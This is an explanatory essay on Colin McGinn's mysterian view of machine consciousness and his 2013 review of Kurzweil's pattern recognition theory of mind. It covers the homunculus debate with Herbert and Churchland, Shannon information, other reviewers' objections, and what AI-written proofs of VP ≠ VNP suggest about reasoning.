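It might still be possible to copy a brain without a theory, just as bakers used yeast for thousands of years before anyone knew what it was. But someone copying a brain in other materials has to decide what to copy, and without knowing what P is, nobody can tell whether the pattern of firing is enough or the chemistry matters too. Kurzweil expected computer models of all the brain's regions within about twenty years of the 2006 debate, and he assumed the pattern of firing would be enough. Searle thought a simulated brain would not be conscious, any more than a simulated stomach could digest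 a pizza.

On McGinn's view, people have very little evidence for judging whether a machine is conscious. He rejects conversation as a test, and they cannot check for P inside the machine if they have no idea what P is. The best they could do is judge by how closely the machine resembles them, which would be reasonable for a nearly exact copy of a human brain but much less so for a computer. Kurzweil also thinks there is no neutral test, but his reason is that subjective experience lies outside science altogether. McGinn thinks there is an ordinary natural fact about which things are conscious, and that a different sort of mind might be able to discover it.

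### An AI that solves the problem

In May 2026 a reader of McGinn's blog suggested that AI would one day solve the mind-body problem even if people never did. McGinn agreed that this was possible, since an AI "doesn't have the cognitive biases inherent in sensory beings like us". He added that people might be unable to understand its solution even though it was correct. According to Campbell, he had similarly suggested in *The Mysterious Flame* that genetic engineering might produce people with the enhanced minds they would need.

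An AI may not be free of human biases. Today's chatbots learn largely from what people have written, so they may pick up human concepts from it. McGinn's argument about bats also implies that an AI without experiences would know as little about any experience, including ours, as people know about what echolocation is like for a bat. So either the AI would have to be conscious already, or it is possible to understand experience without having any, in which case the argument fails.

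If an AI did find the answer, people might be able to use the theory even if nobody could understand it. It might predict when patients under anaesthetic lose consciousness, and doctors could check those predictions. If the predictions were correct, doctors would have some reason to trust the theory's conclusions about whether machines, including the AI itself, are conscious.

McGinn's other recent posts on AI are mostly about its effects on the world. In September 2026 he wrote in *AI Arms Race* that AI was likely to set off an arms race between nations, particularly China and the United States. A few months earlier, in *Biology and Physics*, McGinn (2026) had complained that physics is too mathematical and suggested that AI might take over the calculating so that people could "focus on the interesting stuff".

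In the 2026 debate McGinn is closest to those who say that nobody knows whether AI can be conscious. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, argues that people will have made thousands or millions of possibly conscious systems before they can tell whether any of them is. He cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers in which 25% expected conscious AI within ten years and 70% by 2100. The neuroscientist Steve Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default*, finds confident statements on either side dubious. According to NeuroLogica Blog's *Richard Dawkins Discovers AI and Philosophy* (2026), the biologist Richard Dawkins has written that the chatbot Claude is probably conscious. Seth, Block and Tononi (2026), in *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be*, hold that intelligence alone is not enough for experience, and Seth (2026), in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*,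 thinks consciousness is more likely to belong to life than to computation. Nagel, to whom McGinn owes much, calls the idea of conscious AI "ridiculous", according to Gardels (2026), in *The 2026 Berggruen Philosophy Prize Goes To Thomas Nagel*. McGinn's doubts about the Turing test and strong AI put him near the sceptics, but his mysterianism gives him no grounds for ruling out conscious machines. He is more pessimistic than Schwitzgebel, who says only that the answer will come too late.

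## What did McGinn object to in Kurzweil's theory of mind in 2013?

Kurzweil's 1999 book was mainly about when computers would overtake brains. *How to Create a Mind* (2012) proposes that brains think by recognising patterns. In "Homunculism", his review of the 2012 book in The New York Review of Books of 21 March 2013, McGinn objected that recognising patterns is only part of what minds do, and that the neurons in Kurzweil's theory don't recognise anything.

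### From strokes to APPLE

Kurzweil's pattern recognition theory of mind concerns the neocortex, the wrinkled outer layer of the brain. In a 2013 Fortune interview, *Can we reverse engineer the brain*, he says that the neocortex makes up 80% of the human brain and consists of about 300 million copies of one module, each with roughly 100 neurons. He says the modules all run the same algorithm, and admits that this goes against the spirit of much neuroscience, which assumes that different regions run different algorithms for different jobs.

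McGinn illustrates the theory with the printed word APPLE, in a part of his review reprinted in Berfrois' *Mind Out*. When someone looks at the letter A, some recognisers respond to its parts: a horizontal bar and two angled lines that meet at a point. A recogniser for A combines their results. Other recognisers do the same for P, L and E, a higher-level one combines the letters to recognise APPLE, and recognisers for sentences are at a higher level still. Kurzweil calls the arrangement hierarchical because the brain has to recognise the parts of a pattern before it can recognise the whole.

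Some parts count for more than others, and context matters too. Suppose, hypothetically, that the recogniser for E normally fires only when it detects all four of the letter's strokes. After A, P, P and L, the next letter is very likely to be E, so the threshold drops to three strokes. The recogniser now accepts a smudged E with one stroke missing, but it also accepts an F, which has three of the same strokes, so a reader may see APPLE where the page has APPLF. McGinn compares this to the way people recognise a face that is in shadow or drawn as a caricature.

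Kurzweil's theory depends heavily on the modules being uniform. He uses this uniformity to explain why one part of the brain can take over another's work after an injury. It also lets him treat an account of reading as an account of thinking in general, and conclude that engineers who built the right recognisers would have built a mind.

McGinn also noticed that the theory closely resembles the word-recognition machines Kurzweil had invented. In his New Yorker review, *Ray Kurzweil's Dubious New Theory of Mind*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2012) thought Kurzweil had reverse-engineered his own companies' computers instead of the brain. The resemblance is a reason to be suspicious, but not an argument against the theory, since an engineer might happen to build something that works like a brain.

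### Itches, moods and intentions

McGinn wrote that "pattern recognition pertains to perception specifically, not to all mental activity" (quoted by the historian Patrick McCray in *Brain Building?*, 2013). He complained that Kurzweil made no serious effort to go beyond perception. He said the theory leaves out emotions and moods, pains, pleasures and itches, imagination, reasoning and calculation, willing and intending, and talking silently to oneself.

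This is a little unfair to Kurzweil, who does try to extend the theory. He says that people store memories as sequences of patterns, so remembering a face would use some of the same modules as seeing it. A defender might similarly treat imagination as the hierarchy running from the top down, from the idea of an apple to its shape and colour, with no apple present. That seems a reasonable start on explaining imagination and inner speech, which resemble seeing and hearing.

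Intentions are harder to explain as pattern recognition. Recognising an apple means correctly identifying something that is already there, whereas an intention to buy one is about something the person has yet to do. Itches are harder still. A module could detect that something was irritating the skin without feeling an itch, just as a smoke alarm detects smoke without feeling anything.

Kurzweil's treatment of emotion suggests that he felt the difficulty. According to Marcus, Kurzweil links emotion and moral judgement to spindle cells, an unusual kind of neuron, but gives no references and very little direct evidence. Special cells are an odd requirement for a theory built on one uniform module. Kurzweil told Fortune that "expressing love in a convincing way" is at the cutting edge of human intelligence, but that is a skill, and McGinn was asking about the feeling.

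Edward Feser, a philosopher in the tradition of Aristotle and Aquinas, thinks the theory fails even for printed words. In *Kurzweil's Phantasms*, published in First Things, he argues that pattern recognisers could produce only something like mental images, whereas thinking requires concepts. An image of a triangle always shows a particular kind of triangle, but the concept applies to all of them. He asks whether a module that responds to PEAR represents pears, the word "pear" or just a set of shapes that looks like the word. He says adding modules wouldn't settle the question, because any system of material processes is open to several interpretations.

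McGinn could not easily use this argument, because he thinks every mental act depends completely on the brain. If the argument works, it applies to neurons as well as computers, and Feser concludes that abstract thought is not a material process in the brain.

### Who does the recognising?

The homunculus (or "little man") fallacy is to explain what a person does by crediting parts of the brain with the same abilities. If we say that someone can read because a part of their brain reads, we still need to explain how that part reads, and a smaller reader inside it would only raise the question again.

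McGinn thinks Kurzweil describes neurons as if they were little people, or homunculi. Kurzweil writes that neurons "see" a pattern and "shout", when they only fire in response to a stimulus. *Neuroscience and the Homunculus Fallacy* (Piippo, 2013) quotes McGinn also complaining that even sober neuroscience textbooks describe parts of the brain as processing information and sending signals. He says the brain is a collection of cells, "much like the liver or the heart", and that nobody has observed information passing through it the way they have observed chemicals.

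McGinn compares neurons to telephone lines. The wires just carry current, and people say they convey information only because there are conscious people at either end. In the same way, he says, neurons are the causal background to what a person knows and understands. He worries that people who describe neurons as though they were little persons will overestimate how close they are to explaining the mind.

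Dennett gives the usual defence of homunculi, which allows them as long as each one is simpler than whatever it helps to explain. A theorist can divide a reader into letter detectors, and letter detectors into line detectors, until a single neuron could do the remaining work. The regress stops there because that work doesn't need a mind. Conscious Entities (2013), a blog on the philosophy of mind, accepts the idea but prefers to call these parts black boxes, since a homunculus by definition has all human abilities. It adds that Dennett now thinks he badly underestimated how complex neurons are. That complexity makes the hierarchy longer, but it can still end in something simple.

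Kurzweil's theory has the structure that Dennett recommends. The lowest recognisers detect only a bar or a curve, which is much simpler than reading, and Kurzweil could say that they fire when a bar is present instead of saying that they "recognise" it. So the theory doesn't have to commit the fallacy. But restated this way, it describes many cells firing in response to shapes, and it is no longer obvious why that should amount to understanding a word. McGinn's complaint about language doesn't refute the theory, but it shows how much of the theory's appeal comes from verbs like "recognise".

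### Wings and birds

On 23 May 2013, The New York Review of Books published a letter from Joe Herbert, an emeritus professor of neuroscience at Cambridge, with McGinn's reply. Herbert called McGinn's review of Kurzweil's book "devastating" and agreed that brains and computers may both recognise patterns but in different ways. But he thought McGinn was wrong about neurons. He argued that assemblies of neurons do recognise, read and understand, because feeling hungry or recognising a friend depends on particular patterns of neural activity. He wrote that the brain generates the mind "as wings enable flight", although nobody yet knows how.

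Herbert also rejected the comparison with the liver, because the brain's main function is to receive and process information. If he overhears someone speaking Polish, he understands nothing, but it is still information. Likewise, the exact form of a signal between nerve cells determines how the receiving cells respond, whether or not a neuroscientist can decode it. He said that the brain can decode it, and that the brain "is the 'person'".

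McGinn replied that Herbert's analogy counted against him, because wings enable a bird to fly but it is the bird that flies. He allowed that when he thinks about London, someone might loosely say that the accompanying brain process is thinking about London, as shorthand for saying that McGinn is. But much of what neurons do accompanies no mental act, and in those cases the shorthand has nothing to stand for. This would apply to Kurzweil's lowest-level recognisers, since people who read APPLE are not usually aware of picking out its strokes.

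As for Polish, McGinn said it counts as information only because somebody can understand it. "All information is information—to some conscious agent", he wrote.

McGinn is right about the birds. Reading depends on neurons, but this does not show that neurons read. However, biologists can explain flight only because wings generate lift. Generating lift is literally what wings do, and it explains how the whole bird flies, though it is not itself flying. Neuroscientists need a comparable term for what neurons do when a person reads, and "processing information" might be that term.

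### Information without a reader

One technical sense of "information" requires no conscious user. The American mathematician Claude Shannon introduced it in 1948 for communication engineering and deliberately set meaning aside. In his theory, a signal carries information about something to the extent that knowing the signal reduces uncertainty about that thing.

Take a neuron that responds to horizontal bars, and suppose that a bar is present half the time. If the neuron fires whenever there is a bar and never otherwise, its firing carries one bit of information, enough to settle one yes-or-no question. If it fires at random, it carries none. If it is wrong a fraction *e* of the time, whether or not a bar is present, the amount in bits is

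1 + *e* log₂ *e* + (1 − *e*) log₂ (1 − *e*),

which is about 0.53 for a neuron that is wrong one time in ten. Nothing in the calculation mentions anybody who understands the signal. Tree rings carried information about the ages of trees long before anyone counted them.

So McGinn's statement that all information is information to a conscious agent is false of information in Shannon's sense, which neuroscientists often use. But information in this sense is very common. The level of an enzyme in the liver carries information about how much alcohol a person drinks, so Shannon's sense does little to support Herbert's claim that the brain is different from the liver. Herbert needs to add that the brain's signals have the function of guiding the animal's behavior. That seems true, and a signal can have such a function without a conscious user, just as a heart can have the function of pumping blood.

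McGinn's telephone analogy is also flawed, because the people on a telephone line would know things without the line, but there is no person at the end of the neurons who would know anything without them. Freethought Blogs' *Yes, Your Brain Certainly Is a Computer* (2016) gives the example of its author, who can draw a rough dollar bill from memory but not a crystal of fletcherite, a mineral he has never seen. Something in his brain must account for the difference, and presumably it is still there when he is asleep. This stored trace explains what he can do, whereas McGinn says that talk of information in the brain is "entirely derivative" from what people consciously know.

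None of this establishes Herbert's claim that neurons understand. A signal can carry information and guide behaviour without anything understanding it, as happens in a thermostat. In *Reductionism ad absurdum*, the neuroscientist Lance Nizami makes a related complaint about his colleagues. He says that when they decode an animal's nerve signals in the laboratory, they are standing in for an observer that their theory requires inside the animal's brain.

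McGinn had a similar argument a year later with Patricia Churchland, whose book *Touching a Nerve* he had also reviewed. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, she pointed out that scientific language changes. For example, "atom" originally meant something that couldn't be split, and physicists kept the word after they had split one. She wrote that brains sleep and remember places, and that McGinn should "get used to it". He answered that his point wasn't about words, and that it is factually false to say that groups of neurons make decisions. Churchland is right that scientists may give "remember" a new sense, but if it means only that the brain stores a trace, it doesn't follow that the brain remembers as a person does.

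### Other reviewers, and Kurzweil's silence

Prospect's *Delusions of a "besotted technophile"* (2013), a review dated the day before McGinn's, made nearly the same complaint. It called Kurzweil "a professor of transferred epithets" who describes small groups of neurons as "considering their inputs" and forming "expectations". Kurzweil also finds information in single carbon atoms. The reviewer argued that applying the same words to atoms, brains, computers and people creates the illusion that Kurzweil has crossed the gap between brain and mind.

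Marcus had a different kind of objection, which Kurzweil could have answered with experiments. Kurzweil never built a computer model of his theory to compare its predictions with how people behave. Marcus also found the theory unoriginal, since it resembles the neocognitron, a model of vision from 1980, and more recent work by the entrepreneur Jeff Hawkins. Kurzweil cites no psychological studies, and his theory explains too little, since rodents presumably recognise patterns hierarchically too but don't talk.

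Marcus thought that almost anything a creature does could count as hierarchical pattern recognition at some level, while McGinn thought that most of the mind plainly isn't pattern recognition. They were using the term differently. Kurzweil's theory leaves out much of the mind if "pattern recognition" means what happens when someone reads a word, and it explains very little if the term means almost anything a brain does.

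McCray reports that the neuroscientist Christof Koch also criticized the book in Science, calling Kurzweil's knowledge of neuroscience inadequate and his claim that AI models would soon show how the brain works "complete bosh". McGinn was milder, calling the book "interesting in places, fairly readable, moderately informative, but wildly overstated".

Kurzweil took no part in the exchange with Herbert, and he seems not to have published a reply to McGinn's review. Campbell (2014) notes that Kurzweil's book mentions McGinn only in passing and leaves out his mysterianism.

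### What AI-written proofs show

McGinn listed reasoning and calculating among the things that pattern recognition leaves out. In 2012 Marcus also thought that hierarchical pattern recognisers couldn't come close to doing anything that required complex inference. His example was a Google system that had learned on its own to recognise cats from ten million YouTube videos but scored only 15.8% when sorting images into twenty thousand categories.

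AI has improved a great deal since then. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen" (November 2026) that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP on 23 November 2026, both with versions that can be checked by the program Lean. The problem had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Their formulas are the same except that some terms of the determinant have minus signs. The determinant can be calculated quickly, but the proofs show that no polynomial in the size of the grid bounds the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent.

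Today's leading AI models are neural networks that learn from vast numbers of examples. If such systems can prove a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for over four decades, it is much less obvious than it was in 2013 that reasoning needs a fundamentally different mechanism from pattern recognition. McGinn's confidence on this part of his list now looks misplaced.

The proofs don't vindicate Kurzweil's theory, however. Kurzweil was unimpressed by neural networks and preferred hierarchical hidden Markov models, the statistical method behind his speech-recognition software. Modern models also work through a problem in many steps. Whether the whole process counts as pattern recognition depends on how broadly one uses the term, which was Marcus's complaint.

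The proofs also don't show how the neocortex reasons. Antikythera's *Ourselves* reports that neuroscientists have pointed out several differences between brains and artificial networks. Real neurons communicate in spikes and are vastly more complex than artificial ones, and the method engineers use to train networks isn't biologically plausible. The philosopher Paul Thagard (2026) also considers generative AI a poor model of human minds and brains. Herbert had made the general point in 2013 that two things can do the same job in different ways.

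The rest of McGinn's list is unaffected, because a proof can be correct even if its author has never had an itch or been in a bad mood. McGinn could also deny that the machines reason, on the grounds that only a conscious subject can. That would repeat his point about neurons rather than support his objection that pattern recognition covers too few of the things minds do.
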